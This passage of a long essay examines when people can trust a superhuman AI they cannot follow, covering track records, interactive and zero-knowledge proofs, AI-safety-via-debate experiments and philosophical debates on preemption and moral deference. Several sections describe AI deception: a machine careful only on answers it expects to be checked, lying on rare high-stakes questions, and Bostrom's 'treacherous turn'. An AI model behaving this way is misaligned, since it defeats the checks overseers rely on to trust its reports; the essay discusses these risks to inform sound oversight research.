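People may have to ask whether a machine is misleading them, as they would with a human informant, but without the usual safeguards, since a machine doesn't risk losing a licence or friends. Hardwig noticed that questions about an expert's bias and honesty matter more to laypeople than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the arguments themselves. If a machine is far enough ahead, even experts will be laypeople, unable to test its arguments.

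*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) sets two conditions, besides accuracy, for relying on a generative AI system. The system must be able to signal where its reliability ends, and its users must be able to inspect and contest the basis for its claims. The second condition is hard to meet when nobody can follow that basis, unless users can contest a claim without following the reasons for it.

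### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that authors couldn't write realistic characters much cleverer than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argued that anyone who could predict every move of a much stronger chess player could play just as well by making those moves. Yet a beginner who can't predict any of the moves can be almost certain that the stronger player will win.

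Chess ratings turn this into numbers. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system for chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 points raises it to about 99%. The ratings are calculated only from past results, without any analysis of why a move is good. A spectator can have good reason to think that a chess program's strange move is sound, because programs that play such moves keep winning.

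The prediction depends on more than strength. The spectator has to know what the player is trying to do, since a champion who has taken a bribe will use their skill to lose. The starting position also matters. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo when he started with two extra stones on the board. The prediction also requires that everyone can recognise a win.

### Where the record runs out

The main objection to relying on a track record is that people most want a superhuman machine's help with questions whose answers they can't check, unlike the result of a chess game.

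Suppose a machine has correctly answered 1,000 questions that people could check. If the next question is drawn at random from the same pool, people can be fairly confident that the machine's chance of getting it wrong is below 0.3%, because a machine with a higher error rate would answer all 1,000 correctly less than one time in twenty. But a question that nobody can check doesn't come from that pool. It is probably harder, and it may need methods that the earlier questions didn't test. KataGo had an excellent record when Pelrine beat it with the encircling trick, but that record included hardly any games of that kind.

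A machine that can tell which of its answers people will check might be careful only with those. People can partly guard against this by asking about things they will find out later, such as next month's measurements. When answers are hard but not impossible to check, people can also check a random few without warning. Neither method helps with answers that nobody will ever be able to check.

Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give true results across a suitable range of cases, which is more than a track record. This definition is better, but people still learn about the tendency from cases they have checked, and they need some understanding of the machine or the subject to judge how far it extends. Durán also mentions Humphreys's worry that a system can be right nearly always and still make a few errors so serious that nobody should rely on it.

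### Two graphs and a coin

Some claims can be tested without any record. The standard example uses graphs, which are points joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, although each has six points and six lines, with two lines at every point.

Anyone can see the difference between two graphs with six points, but it can be very hard with thousands. Showing a relabelling that turns one graph into the other proves that they are isomorphic. Proving that no such relabelling exists looks much harder, because 60 points already have more possible relabellings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

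In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a powerful *prover* to convince a much weaker *verifier* that two graphs are not isomorphic:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she started with.
4. They repeat this, with a new coin toss and a new relabelling each time.

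If the graphs really are different, a powerful enough prover will always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph could equally well have come from either of them, so nothing in it reveals how the coin fell. The prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

This holds however clever the prover is, because if the two graphs are the same, the scrambled graph doesn't show which one it came from. The verifier must keep her coin tosses secret, but she doesn't need to know whether the prover is honest or has been right before. She understands why a false claim would probably fail the test, even though she doesn't understand why these two graphs are different.

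The figure of about one in a million is the chance that a false claim would pass, not the chance that a claim that has passed is false. If the verifier had good reason to think beforehand that the claim was a thousand times more likely to be false than true, then after 20 right answers the chance that it is false is still about one in a thousand. Ten more rounds would bring that down to about one in a million.

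The same test can work for someone who lacks the relevant concept. A person who can't tell red from green shows a friend a red ball and a green ball, hides them behind her back, and swaps them or doesn't. She then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. After 20 right answers, she knows that the balls differ in some way her friend can detect. She still doesn't know what red looks like, or even that the difference is one of colour, because her friend could be relying on a scratch. People could perhaps use this test when an AI reports a property they have no concept for. If it reports that two batches of a material differ in that property, engineers can shuffle samples from both and ask it to sort them.

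### How much a verifier can learn by asking

Computer scientists use the name IP, for "interactive proof", for the set of all questions that people could settle in this way. The verifier has to work quickly and may toss coins, while the prover can have unlimited computing power. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that

IP = PSPACE

PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who would win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size, if both sides played perfectly. A complete winning strategy might be far too long to write down. Shamir's theorem means that a prover who knows the answer can still convince a quick verifier of it by answering the verifier's questions.

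Shamir's proof builds on a way of checking an enormous sum, which also works on a tiny one. Take the formula

f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy

and add up its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9. If there were 100 variables instead of two, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values, far too many to add up. The verifier can check the total like this:

- The prover states the total, and also gives a formula for what it comes to if one adds up over y but leaves x alone. Here that is f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 7x + 1.
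- The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
- She chooses x at random from a million numbers. If she chooses 500, the prover's formula gives 3,501, and the prover now has to justify that figure in the same way, with only y left.

Suppose a cheat claims that the total is 11. He has to give a different formula, such as 9x + 1, because its values at x = 0 and x = 1 must add up to 11. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so his formula is almost certainly wrong at the verifier's random x. At 500 it gives 4,501, and he then has to defend this false value as the total of a shorter sum. When the verifier has chosen a number for every variable, she works out f once and catches him. With 100 variables this takes about 100 rounds, and the cheat's chance of getting through is at most one in 10,000.

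The theorem applies only to precisely stated questions. It also assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power, while a real machine might have the right answer but lack the computing power to respond to all the verifier's questions.

### Learning that and nothing of why

In the graph test, the prover only ever tells the verifier which graph she chose, and she knew that already. By the end she is convinced that the graphs are different and has learned nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea of a *zero-knowledge* proof in 1985. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced the whole conversation by herself, without the prover. (The graph test passes only if she follows the rules. If she sent in some third graph, she might learn which of the two it matched.)

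Map colouring gives another example. Some maps need only three colours, rather than four, to make neighbouring regions different. Suppose a prover has found a way to colour a certain map with three colours and wants to convince a verifier of this without revealing the colouring. He shuffles the three colours at random, paints the map accordingly and covers every region. The verifier picks one border, and the prover uncovers the regions on either side, which should be different colours. Then he shuffles the colours and starts again.

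In each round, the verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random, which she could have chosen herself. But if three colours aren't enough for the map, every painting has at least one border with the same colour on both sides. If there are 100 borders, a cheat goes undetected in a single round at most 99 times in 100, and through 1,000 rounds at most about once in 23,000 attempts.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption is possible, there is a zero-knowledge proof of any claim that has a written proof short enough to check, including theorems proved in Lean. So in principle Alpöge could have convinced everyone that the Riemann hypothesis is true without releasing any part of his files. People would have known that it was true, but they would have had no proof to shorten or explain and would have gained none of the abilities on Hills's list.

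Knowledge gained this way is also hard to pass on. A recording of the session won't convince anyone else, because the verifier could have faked it. Other people must run the test themselves or take her word for it, as Ben takes Ann's.

### When the verifier is a person

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the verifier with a person and the prover with a language model. The person can ask the model anything, but an answer counts as evidence only if it comes from a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. That chance comes from the structure of the task, so the claim doesn't have to resemble anything people have checked before, which avoids the main objection to track records.

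One of their examples is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organiser checks one requirement at random. Suppose there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks one. Each check then has one chance in 200 of finding the conflict, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 600 checks. Going through all 200 in order would be quicker. Random checks save work only if a false claim fails a large share of them, as in the graph test. In Shamir's kind of proof, the algebra turns a single mistake in the sum into a wrong answer to almost every question the verifier might ask.

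People also make mistakes. If someone carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, a true claim has only about an 82% chance of passing 20 checks. Adding checks keeps out more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Zhang and colleagues work out when both kinds of error stay acceptably rare. Their simulations used a second language model in place of the person, so they did not measure how reliably real people would do the checking.

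### Debate

Most questions people care about don't have a neat mathematical test. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. Each system tries to win, so it has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes.

Suppose one debater claims to know the total of a column of a million numbers, and the other says the total is wrong. The judge can't add up the column, but she can ask the first debater for the totals of the top and bottom halves, check that they add up to the claimed total, and ask the second debater which half's total is wrong. They then split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, the debaters disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up to settle the dispute.

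Irving and colleagues calculate that a quick judge could use debate to settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters played perfectly. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

An informal argument may never narrow down to something the judge can look up. A dishonest debater can also give a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong. Researchers proposed a form of debate in 2025 that should reduce this problem, but experiments are needed to find out how well judges do in practice.

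Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on claims about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised it to 65.3%. Talking to a single AI adviser, who argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others, didn't help.

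The results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could have been due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on coding and logic problems, and had a critic comment on each proposed answer. This helped in three of the five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

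Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding makes sense because a critic helps by telling the judge where to look, and the judge still has to do the checking. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

Debate also helped in the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues. When they added a critic rewarded for exposing wrong answers, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it using the true answers. But they had to limit the critic to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. People have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu,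 Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved 369 human judges' verdicts towards whichever side used them, by 8.6 percentage points on average.

A 2025 study, which Elasky and colleagues summarise, compared debate with three other ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate did best, but all four worked less well as the gap between the systems grew. In all these experiments, the researchers had to know the right answers to score the judges. The evidence that debate works is therefore itself a track record on questions that people could check, and it may not carry over to a debate about something that only the debaters understand.

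### What no check covers

A test can show that a formal statement is true, but people have to decide whether it expresses what they meant. Suppose the conference organiser asks for a schedule in which no speaker has to be in two rooms at once, and gets one with no talks in it. The schedule will pass every check because it does exactly what she asked. Even for the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on experts to confirm that the formal statement was the right one.

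That was fairly easy, because the statement is short and uses concepts that mathematicians have had for more than a century. But a machine might one day prove a theorem about objects of its own, defined through thousands of definitions that nobody can follow. People could then run the checkers and know that the theorem was true without knowing what it meant. Hardwig considered a mild case of this, in which an eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He doesn't understand what that means, and he wonders whether he could be said to know it.

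A formal test also can't show that a statement fits the world. A prover might convince engineers that a set of equations implies a bridge will stand, but they would still have to measure the steel. For claims about the world, an experiment can serve a similar purpose to an interactive proof. For example, a drug trial can show that a treatment works when nobody knows why.

Some claims have no agreed test. Zhang and colleagues leave out statements that aren't definitely true or false. Kenton and colleagues name value judgments and open-ended research among the tasks for which people most need something like debate, but they tested it on mathematics, where they could look up the answers. Suppose an AI advises a city to build a tramline instead of a motorway. People can check its arithmetic, and in ten years they can compare its forecasts with the traffic. But they can't settle by experiment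 whether shorter journeys are worth the loss of a neighbourhood. If they can't follow the AI's reasons on such a question, they have to decide whether to let its verdict replace their own reasons, which philosophers call preemption, or to count it as one more reason among them.

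## When should people defer to a mind they cannot follow?

Suppose the councillors deciding on the tramline have found that an AI predicts traffic much better than they do. They expect the trams to run half empty, but the AI predicts full trams. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a view called preemption in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On this view, if the councillors are more likely to reach the truth by believing the AI than by working it out themselves, they should adopt its prediction and stop counting their own reasons for or against it.

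Zagzebski took the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used it to explain political authority. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against her hurry. Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons in the same way. Arnon Keren accepts preemption too, but argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that Zagzebski ignores important differences between the two kinds of authority. One obvious difference is that a law can make it right to stop at a red light, but an expert can't make a claim true by believing it.

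Preemption of beliefs therefore needs its own argument, and the main one is about track records. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do on some kind of question. If I make up my own mind first and then give its answer some extra weight, I will be wrong only as often as the authority when I end up adopting its answer, but as often as before when I don't. So I will do as well as the authority only if I follow it every time.

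Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

### Lackey's objections

Jennifer Lackey (2018) argues in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that preemption leaves people with no defence against an authority who is wrong. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has plenty of evidence against this, but if his word replaces all her reasons on the subject, she can't use any of it.

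Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She says the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because he is surer that the advice is wrong than that the doctor is reliable. Lackey replies that the advice seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills. Comparing an expert's claim with what one already knows is weighing the evidence, which preemption forbids.

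Lackey also worries about people who grow up in a cult. After careful reflection, they may conclude that the leader is their best guide, because he taught them most of what they use to judge him. Someone who later stops believing him may have little to fall back on, since she had no reason to collect other evidence while she trusted him.

Her later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), adds a worse case, which Hexsel describes in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. An American gynaecologist sexually abused thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that he is doing a standard examination, he is making a medical claim, so preemption seems to rule out relying on her own sense that something is wrong. Hexsel replies that preemption applies to what an authority believes, and this doctor doesn't believe what he is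 saying. That may answer the objection to the theory, but the patient has only his words to go on and still has to work out whether he believes them.

Lackey would rather people treat experts as advisers, more like personal trainers than oracles. Jurors already do this when they hear experts from both sides and weigh what they say against the other evidence. An adviser also has to be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, a cancer specialist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but she knows this only because a colleague who had seen the test results told her in a hurry. The diagnosis is right, but Lackey thinks the specialist shouldn't simply announce it, because she couldn't answer if the patient asked how she could tell. A doctor who passes on an AI's diagnosis without being able to follow its reasoning is in much the same position.

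Some people know so little about a subject that they can only take an expert's advice. Lackey answers that even they can weigh evidence about how reliable the expert is, and may rightly give the expert's word so much weight that nothing else matters. This answer concedes a good deal, since weighing the advice of a mind that nobody can follow may often mean simply believing it.

### What preemption leaves untouched

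Thomas Grundmann, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, defends a narrower version in *Preemptive Authority*. In his view, an expert's verdict replaces only the reasons that belong to the expert's field and that the expert has probably already considered. People may still use logic, their knowledge of other fields, and what other experts think.

This deals with many of the absurd cases. The patient has never heard of anyone taking 4,000 pills an hour, which suggests that other doctors would disagree. If a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, physics gives us a reason to doubt it. Grundmann's *Facing Epistemic Authorities* uses the example of Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist who denied that a virus causes AIDS and published this view in leading journals. Laypeople couldn't judge his arguments, but they could find out that his colleagues had considered and rejected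 them.

Grundmann accepts that in an isolated village with nobody else to ask, it could be rational to believe the doctor about the pills, and even the pastor about women. He accepts this because true claims often seem outrageous too. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the third. About 85% of people refuse because the chances look equal, but switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3.

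If machines find truths whose reasons people can't grasp, some of these truths will probably seem outrageous, as AlphaGo's 37th move did. Someone who rejected every claim that seemed absurd would miss them. But Grundmann's safeguards get weaker as a machine's expertise gets broader. Physics lies outside a weather forecaster's field, but a superintelligence might be better than people at physics, meteorology and logic. People would then have little basis for judging its claims except the opinions of other experts, and the only experts of similar ability would be other AIs.

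Grundmann also requires that the authority has already considered the person's evidence, and this condition is more useful. The neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths had no information about why asthmatics did so well, but the doctors did. Under this condition, they could keep using what they knew about intensive care, however accurate the network was.

### A thousand yes-or-no questions

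A simple example shows how much depends on this condition. A machine and a person answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. The machine is right 95% of the time and the person 70%, whichever the true answer is, and their errors are independent, so the person does no worse on the questions that the machine gets wrong. On average, the results are:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
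|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 665 | 285 |
| Machine wrong | 35 | 15 |

They disagree on 320 questions, and the machine is right on 285 of these, or about 89%. If the person always follows the machine, she gets 95% right. If she overrides it on a fifth of the questions, chosen at random, she gets

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

This is Raz's argument in numbers, but it doesn't show that she should ignore her own reasons, because if she weighs both answers correctly, she will side with the machine every time anyway. The odds that the machine is right are 19 to 1, and the odds that she is right are 7 to 3. When they disagree, dividing the first by the second gives odds of about 8 to 1 in the machine's favour, or an 89% chance that it is right.

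Lackey argues against Raz and Zagzebski that one could always follow an authority because its word outweighs everything else. Grundmann objects that we can't just choose whatever weight makes the authority win. He imagines an expert who thinks a claim 55% likely and a layperson who thinks it 10% likely. If the layperson trusts the expert twice as much as herself and takes a weighted average, she ends up at 40%, so she thinks the claim is probably false while the expert thinks it is probably true. But in the yes-or-no example, the weights came from the two track records, so nobody had to choose them to get the right result.

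Weighing her own opinion alongside the machine's also lets her judge when its answer is more likely to be right, which preemption does not. The machine is right about 98% of the time when they agree and 89% when they disagree. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 95% confident in both cases. A doctor would want to know the difference when deciding whether to order another test.

Grundmann could reply that an authority has usually taken into account everything the layperson knows, so the layperson's opinion adds no information. If that is true here, the person and the machine will agree on about 722 questions, and the machine will be right 95% of the time whether she agrees or not. Preemption then gives exactly the right confidence, and weighing her opinion as well would count the same evidence twice. So the dispute in this example depends on whether the person knows anything relevant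 that the machine hasn't already used.

Lackey also proposes following an authority except when one is certain that it is wrong. Suppose the person is certain that the machine is wrong on 20 of the 320 questions where she and it disagree. Overriding it on those 20 helps only if she is right on more than ten of them. If her certainty were unrelated to whether she was right, she would be right on about two. Grundmann cites the psychologist David Dunning's finding that people who know little about a subject are often confident for bad reasons, such as an answer having come to them easily. He admits that only evidence can settle whether Lackey's rule would help. The rule probably would help an expert who knows which kinds of question the machine gets wrong, as the doctors did with asthma.

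The example also leaves out several things that can matter more than the percentages:

- **Stakes.** If the machine's answer is that a bridge is safe and an engineer disagrees, there is an 11% chance that the bridge isn't safe. The engineer can believe the machine and still close the bridge.
- **Shared errors.** Suppose the person gets wrong every question that the machine gets wrong, perhaps because both learned from the same textbooks. Then the machine is always right when they disagree, but their agreement is worth less, because it is right only 93% of the time instead of 98%.
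- **New kinds of question.** The figure of 95% comes from questions that somebody could check, and the machine may do worse on others.

### Bostrom's principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014) to a mind far better than ours at almost everything. His principle of epistemic deference, as the EA Forum summarises it, is that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs, so people should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. Bostrom used the principle in discussing which values to build into a superintelligence. He thought people shouldn't write down a complete list of values, because they would probably make a mistake that the machine could have corrected.

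Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, worry that people who always defer will lose phronesis, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. They instead propose a "principle of epistemic heed", under which people use their own reason as much as possible while heeding the superintelligence whenever possible. A person can do both by working out an answer before looking at the machine's. If she then adopts the machine's answer, she has spent more time, but her answer is as accurate as if she had deferred from the start.

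Bostrom's principle is about what a superintelligence believes, but people would see only what it tells them. Benjamin McMyler notices a similar gap in Zagzebski's argument. He writes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that her first examples concern trusting how another person forms beliefs, not taking the person's word for something. The two usually go together with a friend, but they may not with a machine, just as they didn't with the doctor in Lackey's example.

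Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be an authority, but Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Rico Hauswald (2025) considered the case for "artificial epistemic authorities", and Benjamin Lange builds on his work in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). Lange argues that some AI systems qualify if authority means being reliable and better placed to know, and doesn't require beliefs or an intention to communicate.

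In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) objects that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Andrea Ferrario and two colleagues, argues that AI systems can't be genuine experts, however accurate their predictions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, suggests avoiding the dispute by treating AIs as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they are.

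For someone with a yes-or-no question, it hardly matters whether a reliably correct machine counts as an "authority". Accountability matters more, because a person who could lose her job for lying has a reason not to lie. The definition Lange adopts from Christoph Jäger addresses dishonesty in another way, by requiring an authority to be both in a better position to know and "able, and prepared" to help. A machine that knew everything but would mislead people would not qualify.

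### When the machine might be lying

The yes-or-no example can include dishonesty. Suppose the machine is honest with probability h, and otherwise gives the wrong answer to every question. Someone who always follows it then has a

0.95 × h

chance of being right on each question. This is lower than the person's own 70% when h is less than 0.70/0.95, or about 74%. Below that, she does better alone.

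When they disagree, even a small chance that the machine is lying should lower her confidence in its answer. If that chance is 10% and she has no other evidence about its honesty, her confidence should fall from 89% to about 72%.

Following the machine whenever h is above 74% may seem reckless at first. If h is 75%, people who follow it will be right about 71% of the time on average, compared with 70% if they judge alone. But if the same machine is either honest throughout or lying throughout, they have a three-in-four chance of getting 950 of 1,000 questions right and a one-in-four chance of getting none right. Most people would prefer to judge alone and be fairly sure of getting about 700 right.

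In practice, a machine that always lied would be harmless, because a few questions with known answers would expose it and people could then take each yes as a no. A clever liar would tell the truth almost all the time and lie only on the questions that mattered. Lying on one question in 1,000 would lower its accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if that question was whether to let it run the power grid.

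Bostrom discusses this danger in the same book, under the name "treacherous turn". A machine with a goal that people would oppose might behave well while it was weak, then stop once it was strong enough to achieve the goal anyway. In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher points out a drawback of this suspicion by comparing it with some religious believers' argument that God may allow suffering for good reasons that people can't see. If God might have hidden reasons for anything, it becomes hard to infer God's intentions from events. Similarly, if good behaviour may always be a trick, no amount of it is evidence of honesty.

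Danaher's point is a good argument against complete suspicion, but people can judge a machine by more than how well it behaves. They can study how it works and, where available, use the checks that work against a dishonest prover. The treacherous turn means that Bostrom's principle is only as safe as the evidence that the machine is honest. A superintelligence's knowledge is not evidence of its honesty, and would make it better at lying.

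### Lange's four exceptions

Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. Because a machine has an impressive record, its users may assume that it has considered their reasons when it hasn't. It doesn't hesitate or look embarrassed, so they get less warning when it is wrong. And a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an opaque verdict has no reasons to replace them, whereas a human colleague could usually explain the verdict.

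He therefore recommends deferring to a proven AI system by default, but holding back or reconsidering if

- the question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a person or another AI of similar reliability disagrees
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider

Lange presents this view as an alternative to preemption and treats an AI's output as one reason among others. But the user still defers if none of the exceptions applies, and Grundmann's version of preemption allows much the same exceptions, so in practice people would usually defer in the same cases under either view. Their confidence might still differ in the thousand-question example, since only someone who counts her own opinion will be less sure when she disagrees with the machine.

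Lange expects few current AI systems to meet his standards. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close, because they have been through clinical trials and doctors can question odd results. A machine that nobody can follow would have more trouble meeting them, because people might not notice when a question fell outside the tested area or when the answers were biased. The easiest warning to notice would often be a different answer from another AI.

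### Choosing between machines

Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice doesn't know enough to settle the question directly, but Goldman thought she could still use five kinds of evidence: the arguments on each side, whether other experts agree, the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice who can't follow them. The novice can only notice which expert seems to have better replies, and language models can produce fluent replies whether or not they are right. Lackey's proposal has the same problem. She says that even when we can't tell which adviser is more reliable, we can tell which one explains things more clearly or listens better. Judging advisers this way is useful when choosing a hospital ethicist, but companies can train an AI to seem patient and open-minded,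 and that training won't make its conclusions true.

Agreement between experts can be very strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose two AIs are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors. If both answer yes, the odds that they are right are 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, a chance of about 99.7%. But if the second AI learned to copy the first, its agreement adds nothing, and the chance is still 95%. Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Most pairs of AIs probably fall in between, because they learned from many of the same texts.

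In Grundmann's example, 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time do a calculation separately and all get the same result. Together, they outweigh a single expert who is right 90% of the time. If each is right 51% of the time, 55 of them are enough. A thousand copies of one AI, however, may provide little more evidence than one copy, because their answers aren't independent.

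If the two independent AIs disagree, their answers cancel out, and a person who is right 70% of the time should go with her own judgment. Her opinion, which made no difference when there was one machine, now determines her choice. This is awkward for the original version of preemption because, as Lackey points out, two authorities who contradict each other can't both replace a person's reasons, and choosing between them requires weighing. But the person may be right less than 70% of the time on questions hard enough that two superhuman machines disagree.

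A novice also has a harder time judging the credentials and interests of a machine than those of a human expert. If the machine's makers have tested it, the novice has to trust the makers, who want to sell it. Two AIs from competing companies at least have makers with different interests, though both companies may reward answers that please the customer.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but can see whether the predicted eclipse happens. The council could ask two AIs to predict next month's traffic on twenty streets before it listened to either about the tramline. This wouldn't help much with a prediction about the next century, where the council might do better to keep its options open than to choose which AI to believe.

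### Deferring on right and wrong

Bernard Williams was among the philosophers who objected to taking someone else's word on a moral question. He wrote that there are, "notoriously, no ethical experts". He found it absurd that a student should accept a moral conclusion on a professor's authority without having followed the professor's reasoning.

Hills thinks the problem with moral deference is that the person who defers lacks understanding. Someone who keeps a promise just because an adviser recommended it has done the right thing, but not for the reason that makes it right. Sarah McGrath argues that we may not be able to identify moral experts, even if they exist. We can often find out who is good at predicting the weather without knowing any meteorology, but we have no independent, uncontroversial way to check who is getting moral questions right.

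McGrath's explanation seems to apply to more than morality. If deferring to an AI about justice is doubtful because nobody can check its answers, then deferring to it about the distant future should be as doubtful. And some moral advice is fairly easy to check, because the adviser only has to point out a factual mistake or a contradiction.

Sliwa thinks moral deference is often sensible. A person who suspects that she is biased can't fix this by thinking harder, because the bias will affect that thinking too, and she may talk herself out of good advice. Lackey rejects preemption but gives a persuasive example in its favor. Someone who knows that he is bad at noticing sexism, and that his colleague is good at it, will probably do better to take her word than to weigh it against his own unreliable impressions. If he is deciding whom to promote, it matters more to the candidates that he is right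 than that he understands why.

This is a good reason to doubt any rule against moral deference, but it depends on him knowing that his colleague is good at noticing sexism. He could have learned this from cases in which she pointed something out and he later saw that she was right. With a superhuman machine, such cases might not exist for the questions where people most need its advice.

A perfectly reliable moral adviser would have told a slave owner in 1750 to free the people he enslaved. He might have found this outrageous, and he should have done it anyway. But a bad adviser could have recommended something terrible that seemed no more outrageous to him, and no later event, such as a predicted eclipse, would have shown him which adviser was right. The advisers' reasons could have helped him tell them apart. The good adviser could have pointed to the suffering of the people he enslaved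 and asked what justified it, a question he was able to understand. Lackey's adviser is therefore more useful here than Zagzebski's authority.

If no one could understand a machine's moral reasons, people would have no way to check its verdict, and it would be very risky to act on the machine's advice alone when the act seemed monstrous. Following harmless advice is less risky because people lose little if it is wrong. If a machine advised against something that everyone thinks is fine, people could stop doing it while they looked for a reason.

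Most practical questions mix facts and values. The council could use the AI's prediction of passenger numbers instead of its own and still decide for itself whether shorter journeys are worth the loss of a neighbourhood. It would have to check that the AI hadn't already made that decision, for example by valuing the neighbourhood only at the price of its houses.

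## How do people react to answers that come without reasons?

If the councillors adopt the AI's forecast, they may have to tell residents that the trams will be full and that nobody can say why. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on how people react to answers given without reasons, but nearly all of them concern questions whose answers somebody could explain, such as who should get a loan.

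### Why a missing reason bothers people

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *Explanation as Orgasm*, argues that people have a drive to explain things, just as they have a drive to have sex. In her account, children keep asking questions because being puzzled is uncomfortable and finding an explanation feels good, not because understanding the world helps them cope with it, although it does. A reviewer of *Explanation and Cognition*, a collection that includes the essay, found it "gonzo" and a little too broad, but the basic idea has lasted. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood*, also treat this curiosity as a drive accompanied by a feeling.

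On Gopnik's view, an explanation can give pleasure without providing a true theory, just as sex doesn't always lead to children. This would help explain why a false explanation can feel so good.

In *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster describe a different wish, the need for closure, which is the desire for a definite answer, whatever it is. This is unrelated to McGinn's cognitive closure. People with a strong need for closure seize on an answer quickly and then hold on to it. The need varies from person to person and with the situation, for example with whether there is a deadline.

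A machine's unexplained answer probably satisfies people's need for closure but not their drive to explain. Süel's team had two definite equations that worked, and they still spent years trying to interpret them. But a councillor who has to vote soon might be happy with a number without an explanation.

### Accuracy or an explanation?

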